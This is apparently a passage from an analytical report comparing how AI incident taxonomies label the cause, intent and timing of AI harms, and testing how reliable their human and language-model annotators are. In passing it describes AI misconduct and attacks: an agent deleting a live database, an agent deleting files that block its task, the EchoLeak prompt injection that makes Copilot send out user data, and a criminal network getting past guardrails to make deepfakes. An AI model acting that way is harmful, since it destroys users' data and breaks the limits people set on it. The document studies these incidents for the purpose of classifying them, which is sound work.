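CSETv0 also loses weak evidence that GMF can record. A CSETv0 annotator who thought an incident was probably a robustness failure had to choose between "robustness", which would look as certain as any other label, and "unknown", which would hide the evidence. A GMF annotator could mark the failure as potential. But CSETv0's three fixed labels are easier to compare across incidents than GMF's open list, and annotators can often apply them without guessing how the model works or what data it learned from.

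### No published agreement figures

Neither Pittaras and McGregor's paper nor the database's GMF page gives an exact-match rate or a kappa for GMF. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses variation between annotators only for CSET's scheme. It is therefore unclear whether two experts who read the same reports would find the same failures.

Pittaras and McGregor regard disagreement between annotators as useful information because, in their view, it occurs when a system and its failures are opaque or hard to diagnose. This is probably true of many incidents, but vague or overlapping labels can also produce disagreement. For example, the paper has "Limited Training Data" where the website has "Limited Dataset". If both names were in use at once, two annotators could agree about an incident and still appear to disagree. The AI Incident Database's later rules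 for new schemes, the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), address part of this problem by calling for definitions "clear enough to resolve classification disputes", but they don't require anyone to measure agreement.

Agreement between annotators would be difficult to measure for GMF. Pittaras and McGregor planned to show new annotators the labels that others had chosen, so that they would consider different points of view. This may improve the labels, but a high kappa could then simply mean that the annotators had copied each other.

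Anyone testing agreement between annotators would also have to decide what counts as agreement, because incidents average nearly four failure labels each. If two annotators each chose four labels and had three in common, a test that required identical lists would score them at zero, even though they shared three of the five failures that either of them named. The score would change again if the test treated "known" and "potential" as different answers.

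## The MIT causal taxonomy and its test with human reviewers

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository directly records whether a person or an AI system caused a harm, which neither CSET's intent fields nor the GMF labels do. It also covers many more incidents than the other two schemes because a language model assigns the labels.

### Definitions written for documents

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues wrote the taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) to sort statements in documents, not events. They collected published lists of AI risks and extracted each item. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version of the paper has 1,725 from 74 documents. A "risk" can be a single line in a table, such as a warning that a chatbot might leak sensitive information.

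Slattery and colleagues started from a scheme that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016 for classifying how an AI could become dangerous. It divided the ways by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. Three of the causes were external to the system: deliberate human action, human mistakes, and the environment. The fourth was the system becoming dangerous on its own. Over three rounds, Slattery and colleagues coded a sample of risks with the scheme and changed the categories where risks did not fit. The final scheme has three fields, and a coder picks exactly one label in each.

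The definitions quoted below come from *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the current web page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository. The descriptions of "other" paraphrase the paper, which describes that label in more detail.

| Field | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | The risk comes from "a decision or action made by humans" |
| | AI | The risk comes from "a decision or action made by an AI system" |
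| | Other | Humans and AI produce the risk by interacting, or the source leaves the cause ambiguous or unstated |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| | Unintentional | The risk is "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk arises "before the AI is deployed" |
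| | Post-deployment | The risk arises once the model is trained and in use |
| | Other | The risk spans both phases, or the source gives no clear time |

"Deployed" means that end users, and not only developers, are using the product.

The MIT taxonomy's definition of "intentional" is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes outcomes that were expected but not wanted. In the hiring tool example, the company's own tests predicted that the tool would reject qualified women, so the outcome is labelled "intentional". Under CSETv1 it would not be, because nobody built or deployed the tool to discriminate.

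The MIT label also depends on whether somebody expected the outcome, not just the system's behaviour. The lender never thought about its scoring tool's effect on recent immigrants, so the tool is "unintentional" under the MIT taxonomy, although CSETv0 would label it "deliberate or expected".

One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Reviewers recorded the cause as the document presented it and tried not to infer intent. If a document presented a risk as one that could be deliberate or accidental, they chose "other". This rule was sensible for a literature review, which aimed to describe what other people had written. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomy reliably.

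### From risks to events

On its *MIT* page, the AI Incident Database applies the taxonomy to 988 incidents. The definitions there still refer to how "the risk" is "presented", and the database labels its description of the scheme provisional. The shares for published risks are based on the 1,480 risks that Slattery and colleagues could code.

| Field | Label | Published risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
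| Entity | Human | 38% | 281 (28%) |
| | AI | 42% | 699 (71%) |
| | Other | 20% | 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 416 (42%) |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 560 (57%) |
| | Other | 30% | 12 (1%) |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 22 (2%) |
| | Post-deployment | 62% | 958 (97%) |
| | Other | 25% | 8 (1%) |

The table's first column of figures counts how often authors wrote about a kind of risk, which has little to do with how often they thought it would happen. The table therefore does not compare forecasts with results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

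The most striking difference is that "other" almost disappears. This is partly because a document can describe a general risk of privacy violations, which may be deliberate or accidental, while a particular violation is usually one or the other. But which one isn't always clear from the reports. CSET's annotators marked intent as "unclear" in 24 of 100 incidents, compared with 12 of 988 here. The incidents and definitions differ, so the rates needn't match, but a twentyfold gap suggests that the language model often picks a definite label where a person would have marked intent as unclear.

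A coder who reads a risk statement can rely on its author to name the cause. But ten reporters may cover the same incident, with one blaming a reckless driver and another blaming the car's software. The rater then has to decide between them, and Slattery and colleagues told their coders to avoid that kind of inference.

The definition of "other" also matters for mixed cases. In the March 2026 paper, it includes risks that arise from humans and AI interacting. On the AI Incident Database's page, it covers only cases where the main cause is neither a human nor an AI, or is ambiguous. The case of the lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citation fits well under the paper's definition of "other", because neither the lawyer nor the chatbot could have caused the harm alone. Under the database's definition, a rater could reasonably choose "human", "AI" or, if the case seems ambiguous, "other".

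Even the timing of an incident can be ambiguous. If a company trains a hiring tool on biased data, the mistake happens before deployment and the harm after it. The database's page defines timing by the stage at which the risk occurs, which points to "post-deployment". But the MIT AI Risk Initiative has also described it as the stage that the harm "stems from", which points to "pre-deployment". Nearly all incidents in the database are labeled "post-deployment", so the model evidently labels them by when the harm occurred. A human rater who looked for the origin of each harm would produce very different figures.

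### Whose intent, if the entity is an AI?

The definition of intent does not specify whose goal or whose expectation counts. This causes little trouble when the entity is a human, although there may still be several humans to choose from. When the entity is an AI, "intentional" has at least three readings:

- The system pursued a goal and the harm was an outcome it expected, as with an agent that deletes files because they block its task.
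- The developer built the system to do the harmful thing.
- The user had the system do it.

Slattery and colleagues' text supports more than one of these. In their methods, they describe intent as concerning the outcome of "an entity pursuing a goal", which suggests that the goal that counts is that of the entity in the first field. But one of their examples of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody programmed to act deceptively, where the intention is the programmer's.

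The ambiguity probably comes from how Slattery and colleagues adapted Yampolskiy's scheme. Yampolskiy used "on purpose" and "by mistake" only for causes outside the system, and had a single category for a system that became dangerous independently. Slattery and colleagues split cause into entity and intent, so coders had to choose an intent label for AI systems too.

Risks coded as both "AI" and "intentional" are fairly rare in the literature. They make up between 8% and 10% of the coded risks, compared with about 23% for those coded as "human" and "intentional". The combination is more common among the incidents. The database has no published table of entity against intent, but its totals are enough to calculate a minimum. There are 416 intentional incidents, and only 289 incidents have "human" or "other" as the entity. Even if all 289 were intentional, the other 127 intentional incidents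 must have "AI" as the entity. So the combination accounts for at least 13% of all the incidents and at least 18% of those attributed to an AI.

Many of these 127 cases are probably ordinary misuse rather than systems pursuing harmful goals of their own. The definition of "AI" gives "generating harmful content" as an example, while the definition of "human" includes the improper use of AI systems. A cloned voice in a scam fits both. A rater could label it "human, intentional" because a fraudster misused a tool, or "AI, intentional" because the system generated the harmful audio and the fraudster expected the result. In the second case, "AI" describes the system and "intentional" describes the fraudster. Anyone looking for misaligned systems in this data would have to read the incidents, because filtering by these two labels would also return scams.

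### A language model as the rater

The labels come from the AI Incident Tracker, which the engineer Simon Mylius developed and which is now part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that he aimed to keep up with a growing number of reports and to apply new taxonomies to old incidents without reclassifying them by hand.

The version Mylius describes used Claude Sonnet to process each incident in two steps. In the first, the model read all the raw reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms, and assigned the causal labels and the type of risk. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from the structured list alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the news reports had contributed to wrong severity ratings. The model still assigned the causal labels while reading the full reports, so a headline that blamed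 "rogue AI" could have influenced its choice of entity.

The tool also stores a short justification and a confidence rating for each decision. These help people find out why a label is wrong, but not how often labels are wrong. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. He gives no such estimate for entity or intent.

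The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which names the company Arcola AI as the operator of the pipeline. This is close to the whole database, since Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that incident IDs had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The database's own page includes only 988 incidents, about three fifths of the tracker's total, so the two sites will give different percentages for the same taxonomy.

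### Deepfakes, fraud and the rise in intent

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, about half of all incidents are currently classified as intentional, whether caused by people or AI systems, and about 2% as pre-deployment. The share classified as intentional and the share attributed to humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This could mean that people increasingly use AI to do harm. It could also mean that the database has received more reports of deepfakes and scams, which almost any rater would call intentional, while the other incidents have stayed much the same.

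Several of the tracker's other trends fit the second explanation. Over the same years, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Reports about systems for generating video, voices or images have increased dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. "Fraud" is a broad label here, because its definition also covers plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery. (It is subdomain 4.3 in the tracker but 4.2 on the repository's current website, where 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons, so matching the two by number would give nonsense.)

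Earlier figures in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* allow a rough test. The domain "malicious actors", which covers intentional misuse, made up 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. If the model labelled such incidents consistently, at least 57% of the 2025 incidents were intentional. That exceeds the 51% for all years, even before counting intentional incidents in other domains. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious-actors domain, 329 were fraud, scams or manipulation.

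The smaller set of 988 incidents provides a second check. The 426 incidents were 35% of the total, so the overview must have covered about 1,217. Assuming that every malicious-actor incident was intentional, one can work out how common intent was among the others:

| | Database page | Tracker overview |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 988 | about 1,217 |
| Malicious actors | 283 | 426 |
| Intentional | 416 (42%) | about 621 (51%) |
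| Intentional, outside malicious actors | 133 | about 195 |
| Share of incidents outside malicious actors | 19% | about 25% |

If the last row had stayed at 19%, the additional malicious-actor incidents would have raised the overall intentional share from 42% to about 47%. The actual share was 51%, so these incidents explain just over half of the increase. The rest could be a real rise in other intentional harm, such as companies going ahead with systems they expected to hurt people. It could also come from changes to the model or its instructions between the two sets, which would affect labels on old incidents as well as new ones.

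Deepfakes and fraud therefore probably account for much of the trend, but perhaps not all of it. A better test would be to remove the malicious-actor incidents with the tracker's filters and see how the intentional share of the rest changes each year. If that share is flat, the trend comes from a change in the mix of incidents. The mix could have changed because deepfake fraud became more common, because people became more likely to report it, or both. Deepfake fraud has very likely grown, since few people had access to convincing voice or video generators in 2021, but we can't tell from voluntary reports by how much.

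### Ten incidents, two reviewers, eight models

All of this relies on the language model's labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared these labels with people's. The study used ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of the taxonomy's seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common domains.

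Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports independently. They followed the instructions that the language model gets and were not allowed to use outside information or anything they already knew about the incident. They classified each incident with five taxonomies:

- the severity of ten kinds of harm
- the risk level under the EU AI Act
- the causal taxonomy
- the seven risk domains
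- the 24 subdomains

The study compared the reviewers' independent answers to get a human baseline. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for every rating. The study used these labels to benchmark eight models. Four were versions of Claude (Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), and the others were Kimi K2.5, GPT 5.2, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each model had to choose one category per field.

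The reviewers often disagreed. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU AI Act, which are "fair" and "moderate" on the usual scale. For the causal taxonomy, the study used exact match because the labels have no natural order. Every model matched the consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other, by a margin the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes as comfortable, so the reviewers must have disagreed on at least some of the causal labels.

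The models did much worse on the EU AI Act, where four of the eight had a negative kappa. The researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every taxonomy. But it was tested on the same ten incidents that had prompted the clarifications, so this result may not hold for others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to hold back some incidents for a later check. The causal result doesn't have this problem, because the models achieved it with the original instructions.

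### What it means to clear the baseline

The models and the reviewers faced different tests, so the comparison does not show that the models are better than people at identifying causes. The baseline is how often two people agreed before they had talked, while the models' scores are how often they matched the label those people chose after talking, which is usually easier to match.

Suppose the reviewers agreed on 24 of the 30 causal ratings, or 80% (an invented figure, not the pilot's result), and the consensus adopted one reviewer's label in each of the other six cases. On average, a reviewer would then match the consensus on the 24 shared ratings and three of the disputed ones, which is 27 out of 30, or 90%. A model that matched the consensus on 26 ratings would exceed the 80% baseline but still do worse than the average reviewer.

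The 90% figure overstates the reviewers' performance because they wrote the consensus themselves. A fairer test would have a third person label the incidents independently, then compare those labels with the consensus, as was done for the models. Mengesha and colleagues used another reasonable design to test their own incident classifier, comparing a language model with a panel of human assessors. For incidents judged to match both parts of a query, the model's results fell within the range of agreement among the humans. However, the assessors judged whether an incident involved a particular subject and risk event, not whether anybody intended it.

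If the definition of intent is vague, two reviewers will disagree more, which also lowers the baseline that the models have to beat. The models could therefore have done well on the causal taxonomy partly because the labels were unclear to the reviewers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls it the least difficult task for the models because every model beat the baseline, but that result depends on the baseline as much as on the models.

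The consensus can also be wrong. The reviewers and the models read the same reports under the same instructions. If every article attributed an incident to a software bug, and a court later found that an employee had sabotaged the system, everybody in the study would have wrongly agreed on "unintentional". The ban on outside information makes the comparison fair, but it means the study measures how raters interpret reports, not how well they identify what happened.

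On the tracker's chart pages, the MIT AI Risk Initiative now makes the more confident claim that the tool's agreement with expert consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and promises an article. On the tracker's home page, it still warns that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The warning is the better guide to the causal labels, because ten incidents were enough to show that the EU AI Act instructions worked badly but are too few to establish how accurate 1,600 labels for intent are.

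### Thirty ratings in one score

The causal score pools 30 ratings, three for each of ten incidents, while there are only ten ratings for the domains. This makes the causal sample look larger, but a third of its ratings concern timing, which hardly varies. The last column shows how much this can matter, using the 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's page. It gives the agreement expected by chance if two raters used each label as often as it appears in the database.

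| Field | Most common label | Share of incidents | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 71% | 58% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 57% | 50% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 97% | 94% |
| All three pooled | | 75% | 67% |

Labelling every incident "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" without reading any reports would match the database on 75% of all causal ratings. The figure for the pilot's ten incidents could be higher or lower, because the researchers chose them to cover all the domains. Still, a pooled match of 75% or 80% is much less impressive than it sounds. Kappa would have corrected for this, but the pilot used only exact match for the causal taxonomy.

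The invented example of 24 matches out of 30 shows what pooling can hide. If the raters always agree on timing, ten of the 24 matches come from that field. The other 14 come from the 20 ratings on entity and intent, so the match on those two fields together is 70%, not 80%. But even the 70% could hide very different results for intent:

| Illustration | Entity | Intent | Timing | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
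| Both fields equally hard | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Disagreement only about intent | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Disagreement only about entity | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

The raters disagree about intent in most of the incidents in the second row and in none of those in the third, but the pooled score is the same. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from it about whether "intentional" is a stable category. Publishing a separate score for each of the three fields would fix this without new data.

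The 30 ratings are also not independent. A rater who decides a fraudster caused an incident will almost certainly call it intentional, while one who blames a badly secured chatbot may well choose "AI" and "unintentional". One disagreement about what happened then produces two mismatches. The pilot therefore provides much closer to ten independent pieces of evidence about causes than 30, and changing one rater's mind about one incident could move the pooled score by almost seven percentage points.

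Some disagreements may also come from having to choose a single label when two fit. Since June 2025, each incident's page in the tracker has included some of the information that this choice discards, in fields for "ambiguities identified" and "alternative interpretations" and a diagram of several potential causes (AI Incident Tracker, 2025). The tracker's charts count only the single labels.

For future work, the MIT AI Risk Initiative proposes that models score how relevant each category is instead of picking one. For example, a model would score all seven domains in the domain taxonomy. The same could be done for entity, although the pilot did not include this. If an attacker tricks a support chatbot into handing over an account, "human" and "AI" could then both get high scores, and a separate intent score could be marked as referring to the attacker.

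## Generative AI incidents with more than one cause

Raters using the MIT taxonomy must choose one entity, even when a person and a system both contributed to the harm. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Megan Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University dropped this restriction. They took 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, all involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video, and recorded every cause they thought applied. They left out the OECD's monitor because it collects entries automatically and defines an incident more broadly.

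Li and a coauthor, Wendy Bickersteth, coded the incidents. Using questions partly adapted from the MIT taxonomy, they recorded whether the nearest source of the harm was mainly human or technical, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. They did not publish these answers separately, but reported counts of "failure modes", a safety engineering term that they widened to include what developers, users and institutions do wrong. The 14 modes fall into four groups by the stage at which the failure arises.

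| Stage | Failure modes, with number of incidents | Sum of the modes | Total given for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Problematic data collection and use 86; poor quality training data 25; resource demands 3 | 114 | 112 |
| Development and evaluation | Hallucination 56; breach of contextual norms 36; weak resistance to adversarial prompts 19; failure of safety guardrails 13; failure of common sense 2 | 126 | 118 |
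| Release | Unanticipated use 6; lack of transparency about the model's limits 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Use | Malicious use 198; undisclosed or unwelcome use 80; improper use 23; contested use 7 | 308 | 301 |
| All | | 557 | 540 |

Malicious use, in which somebody uses generative AI to harm others, applies to 40% of the incidents. It is the only mode that plainly requires an intention to harm. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use" covers cases where people expected human work. For example, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay deceives the teacher on purpose but probably doesn't mean to hurt anybody. "Weak resistance to adversarial prompts" implies that somebody provoked the system, but that person could be a saboteur or a researcher testing it.

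The 40% is high compared with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all types of AI and found that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. This is plausible because malicious use was the most common failure mode for every kind of output except text. But the two studies also had different raters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the press may overreport deepfakes.

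### The lawyer and the chatbot

The Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill had never researched, drafted and filed a motion to set aside a summary judgment by himself. According to a news report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, he began by asking ChatGPT about existing Colorado laws. The answers were accurate, so he also trusted the case citations it gave him. According to Fortune's *Lawyer fired after ChatGPT use is sticking with AI tools* (2023), he realised only after filing the motion that ChatGPT had made up several of the citations.

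Li and Bickersteth (2025), in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, use this case to demonstrate their method. They give it two failure modes: hallucination, because ChatGPT presented false information as fact, and improper use, because Crabill used ChatGPT for professional work without properly reviewing the result. They coded other court filings with invented citations the same way, and they consider both failures necessary for the harm. Without the hallucination there would have been no invented cases to file, and Crabill would presumably have removed them if he had looked them up.

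This is a stronger claim than Li and colleagues make about their data in general. The May 2025 preprint of *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* described most incidents as "caused by" problems of use. In the version published that October, they changed this to "associated with" and called their analysis "strictly correlative", because incident reports rarely contain enough evidence to establish a cause. The court filings are an exception because the chain of events is short enough for a reader to work out what would have happened without either failure. This would be much harder for a biased image generator or an election deepfake.

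The MIT labels for the same case omit the lawyer. On the AI Incident Database's *Incident 615* page, a language model has classified the entity as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional". Someone who searched the database for harm caused by humans would therefore miss this case, even though the lawyer skipped a basic check. Hoffmann's scheme would record both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight.

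No one seems to have wanted the false citations. The database even lists Crabill, his client and the legal system as harmed. But the word "mistakenly" in its description of how he used the invented cases is a judgment about intent, which editors are supposed to leave out under the database's own guide. A coder who relies on this description therefore has little left to decide about intent.

It also doesn't mention what Crabill did afterwards. The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases* says of the disciplinary ruling that the cover-up looks like the main problem, more than the blind reliance on ChatGPT. The judge suspended Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve ninety days. The deliberate cover-up followed a careless filing, so a single intent label for the whole episode would have to ignore one of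 the two acts. Neither of Li and Bickersteth's codes describes the cover-up.

Court filings with AI-generated errors have become common. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that lawyers keep submitting them despite court orders and professional training, and that AI tools made for legal research are less reliable than their sellers claim. She draws on a database of these cases by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, who sorts them by type of error, such as a fabricated case or a false quotation from a real one. These categories don't establish how much of the blame belongs to the tool. A newer sample of generative AI incidents could easily contain a larger share of these mixed cases than Li and colleagues found.

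### When the user wants the harm

Human and technical failures can also combine when a user seeks harmful output. The AI Incident Database's *Generative AI systems* page lists a December 2024 incident in which a cybercrime network called Storm-2139 allegedly used stolen credentials and custom tools to get past an AI system's safety guardrails and generate deepfakes. A coder using Li and colleagues' modes would certainly choose malicious use, and could add failure of safety guardrails, or weak resistance to adversarial prompts if the tools worked by manipulating prompts.

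As with Crabill's motion, a person and a system both contributed. But Crabill would have been glad if ChatGPT had worked properly, while Storm-2139 needed the guardrails to fail. It is also less clear that the harm depended on the technical failure, because the network might have switched to a model without guardrails if these had held. That alternative is realistic for some deepfakes, since every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind a fake nude image was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion.

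Incidents like this seem to be a small part of malicious use. Weak resistance to adversarial prompts and failed guardrails together account for 32 codes, so at least 166 of the 198 malicious incidents have neither. In most of those, the tool probably did what the user asked. Li and colleagues define a guardrail failure as a safety feature that fails or causes a new problem, so a voice generator without guardrails can't have that failure. A company that never built guardrails therefore has fewer failures recorded against it than one whose guardrails somebody broke.

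The coding can also leave out a technical failure that contributed to the incident. Li and Bickersteth describe two men in China who turned photographs into moving deepfakes and fed them to the tax authority's face recognition system. The system accepted the deepfakes, and the men issued fake invoices worth 500 million yuan, about $76 million. The fraud depended on this failure of an AI system, but the only failure mode coded is malicious use. That makes sense if the coding covers only failures of the generative AI, since the deepfake app worked as intended.

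### How many incidents have several causes

Li and colleagues don't say how many of their incidents have more than one failure mode, but an upper limit can be worked out from their totals. The counts for each mode add up to 557, which is 58 more than the 499 incidents. If every incident has at least one mode, at most 58 incidents, or 12%, have more than one. The number would be lower if some incidents had three or more.

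The group totals are slightly lower than the sums of their modes, presumably because an incident with two modes from the same group counts only once. If incidents were counted this way, at most 41 of them, or 8%, involve failures at more than one stage, because the group totals add up to 540, which is 41 more than the number of incidents. The other 17 extra codes would then come from incidents with several modes in the same group.

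At least 16 incidents must span several stages, because an incident can belong to at most four groups and only nine incidents belong to the release group. The number would be as low as 16 only if nine incidents failed at all four stages and another seven failed at three, so the real number is probably much closer to 41.

Some of these incidents involve more than one human decision rather than a combination of human misuse and a technical fault. In 2023 the mental health charity Koko used the language model GPT-3 to help write support messages to about 4,000 people, and critics objected that it had not obtained the recipients' informed consent. Li and Bickersteth code this as problematic data collection and use, which belongs to the design group, and as undisclosed or unwelcome use. The codes cover two stages, but both describe people's decisions, and neither implies that GPT-3 malfunctioned.

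Court filings could be a large part of the rest. Li and colleagues found "erosion of due process" in 13 incidents. If all 13 were filings that they coded as both hallucination and improper use, these would make up almost a third of the 41. At most 23 incidents can involve both hallucination and improper use, because only 23 involve improper use. Li and colleagues have put the complete coded dataset online, so anyone can count exactly how often human use and technical failure occur together.

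### The nearest cause

The share of mixed cases, 8% to 12%, depends on how far back the coders looked for causes. A scheme that allows only one label could therefore lose more information than it seems to.

Li and colleagues' instructions are ambiguous about this. They say they coded "any and all" failure modes that contributed to the harm. But in their summary of the coding scheme, they define a failure mode as the issue that "most proximally" contributed to it, and then tell coders to choose all that apply. Only one cause can be the nearest. In Crabill's case, this would be the failure to check the citations, since it came after ChatGPT had invented them. Li and Bickersteth evidently didn't apply the definition that strictly, because his record lists hallucination.

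The wording may still have discouraged Li and colleagues from coding more distant causes. They write that several of the improper-use incidents show how little the public understands about the limits of generative AI. One example is a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce and said she hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Yet they coded a lack of transparency about a model's limits in only three of the 499 incidents. These findings may be consistent, because users can ignore a developer's clear warning. But a coder looking for every contributing cause would probably have found more than three cases in which users had been poorly informed.

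A strict version of the rule would also change how common each cause appears. Suppose again that 13 court filings have both codes. If the coders had to choose the nearest cause and chose improper use, hallucination would fall from 56 incidents to 43. If they chose hallucination because the invented citations did the damage, improper use would fall from 23 to 10. The coders' choice would therefore affect how much of the problem appears to come from careless users and how much from unreliable systems, even though the events would be the same.

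*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) does limit each of its 1,331 incidents involving children to one primary failure mode, again the one that "most proximally contributed". If a chatbot invents medical advice and a teenager follows it, the hallucination and overreliance modes both seem to apply, but the coder has to choose one. Because no incident can have more than one recorded failure mode, a comparison with Li and colleagues' figures can't show that harm to children has simpler causes.

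Some technical causes will be missing from the records under any classification rule because, as Li and colleagues point out, companies have little reason to publicise them. The true share of mixed cases is therefore probably higher than the recorded share.

### What consensus coding conceals

Li and Bickersteth trained together on a random 10% of the incidents. They then coded the rest independently, meeting occasionally to discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Neither the published paper nor the preprint and its appendix gives an exact-match rate or a kappa, so readers can't tell how often the two disagreed.

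The number of mixed cases also depends on how Li and Bickersteth settled their disagreements. If two coders each give one failure mode to the same 100 incidents and disagree on ten, keeping both modes for those ten would produce ten mixed cases, even though neither coder thought any incident had two causes. The dataset would have no mixed cases if they always picked one mode. Li and Bickersteth could have created some of their overlaps in this way, or removed others. Publishing their independent codes would show whether either happened.

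Even those codes might overstate how clear the categories are. The two coders helped write the definitions, practised on the same incidents and kept discussing cases while coding, so their judgments would tend to converge. Two outsiders working only from the codebook would probably agree less often.

Another rule could increase agreement between coders without giving them more evidence. When a report did not make clear whether anybody had been harmed, Li and Bickersteth assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong and she had suffered significantly as a result. This assumption about harm can also affect how coders classify the cause. If the dog was dying and in pain, the chatbot's advice may have been sensible, and there may have been no system fault. Two coders who both assume the advice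 was wrong are more likely to agree that the chatbot failed, although neither knows whether it did.

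## The Agent Incident Registry and disputed causal roles

Li and Bickersteth's final codes don't show which incidents were hard to classify. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this information by flagging records in which the causal role is debatable. The registry (AIR) has 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

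A search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and researchers' write-ups, produced 602 candidates for the Agent Incident Registry, or 487 after duplicates were merged. Every record needs a retrievable source and a sentence quoted from it. The registry excludes deepfakes and non-generative tools that rank people or decide who is eligible for something, so neither the cloned voice nor the hiring tool would qualify. But it includes researchers' demonstrations and security flaws that may never have harmed anyone.

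### Who acted and how the event came to light

Each record has exactly one causal role. The table paraphrases the paper's brief rules for the roles. "Realized harm" means a real party suffered a consequence. A proof of concept, even one against a live product, doesn't count unless it affected somebody.

| Causal role | When it applies | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system took the consequential step without a person choosing it | 380 | 124 (33%) |
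| AI was the target | Somebody attacked the AI system, or the event exposed it | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Human acted on output | A person took the consequential step on the basis of what the system produced | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Elicitation only | The source only got the system to give a response | 2 | 0 |

Crabill's motion shows how much this differs from the MIT taxonomy. The MIT label for the entity is "AI", but in AIR the natural role would be "human acted on output", because Crabill filed the citations. (The case might not get into AIR at all, since a record must involve something specific to agents, such as the use of tools or retrieval of documents.)

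A separate field records how the event came to light.

| Disclosure class | What it covers | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An attack or attempted attack that somebody observed | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | An event that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | A vulnerability in a product, or a concrete threat to it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | A test led by researchers | 86 | 3 |

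AIR has no field for intent. The category "safety failure" comes closest, because it at least rules out an attacker. Of the 92 safety failures, 82 have the role "agent acted", but they make up only 22% of the 380 records with that role. The other 298 come from attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities and demonstrations, where somebody else often supplied the instructions the agent followed. Someone looking for misaligned agents would do better to filter by both "agent acted" and "safety failure" than by "agent acted" alone, but the results would still include agents that simply made a mistake, like the one that misread a folder name.

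### A clear record

AIR-2022-0001, about the Remoteli posting bot, is one of the easiest records to classify. The agent acted in this case, because the bot ran in a continuous loop, choosing text in response to messages it monitored and publishing it without anyone's approval.

In June 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak (AIR-2025-0039), an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a user's data even though the user never clicked on the email. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The attacker contributed by writing the email, and the user by starting a session with Copilot. But under Kumar and colleagues' rule for such "zero-click" cases, the agent acted if the system made the consequential request "without an intervening human choice". The user chose to consult Copilot but did not choose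 to send the data, so "agent acted" applies.

The record also shows why the registry classifies role, autonomy and harm separately. AIR gives Copilot the lowest of its four autonomy levels, "assistant", because Copilot wasn't carrying out a continuing task of its own, but still counts it as having acted. EchoLeak is not a realized harm because nobody documented harm to a customer, whereas the Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database caused a real loss.

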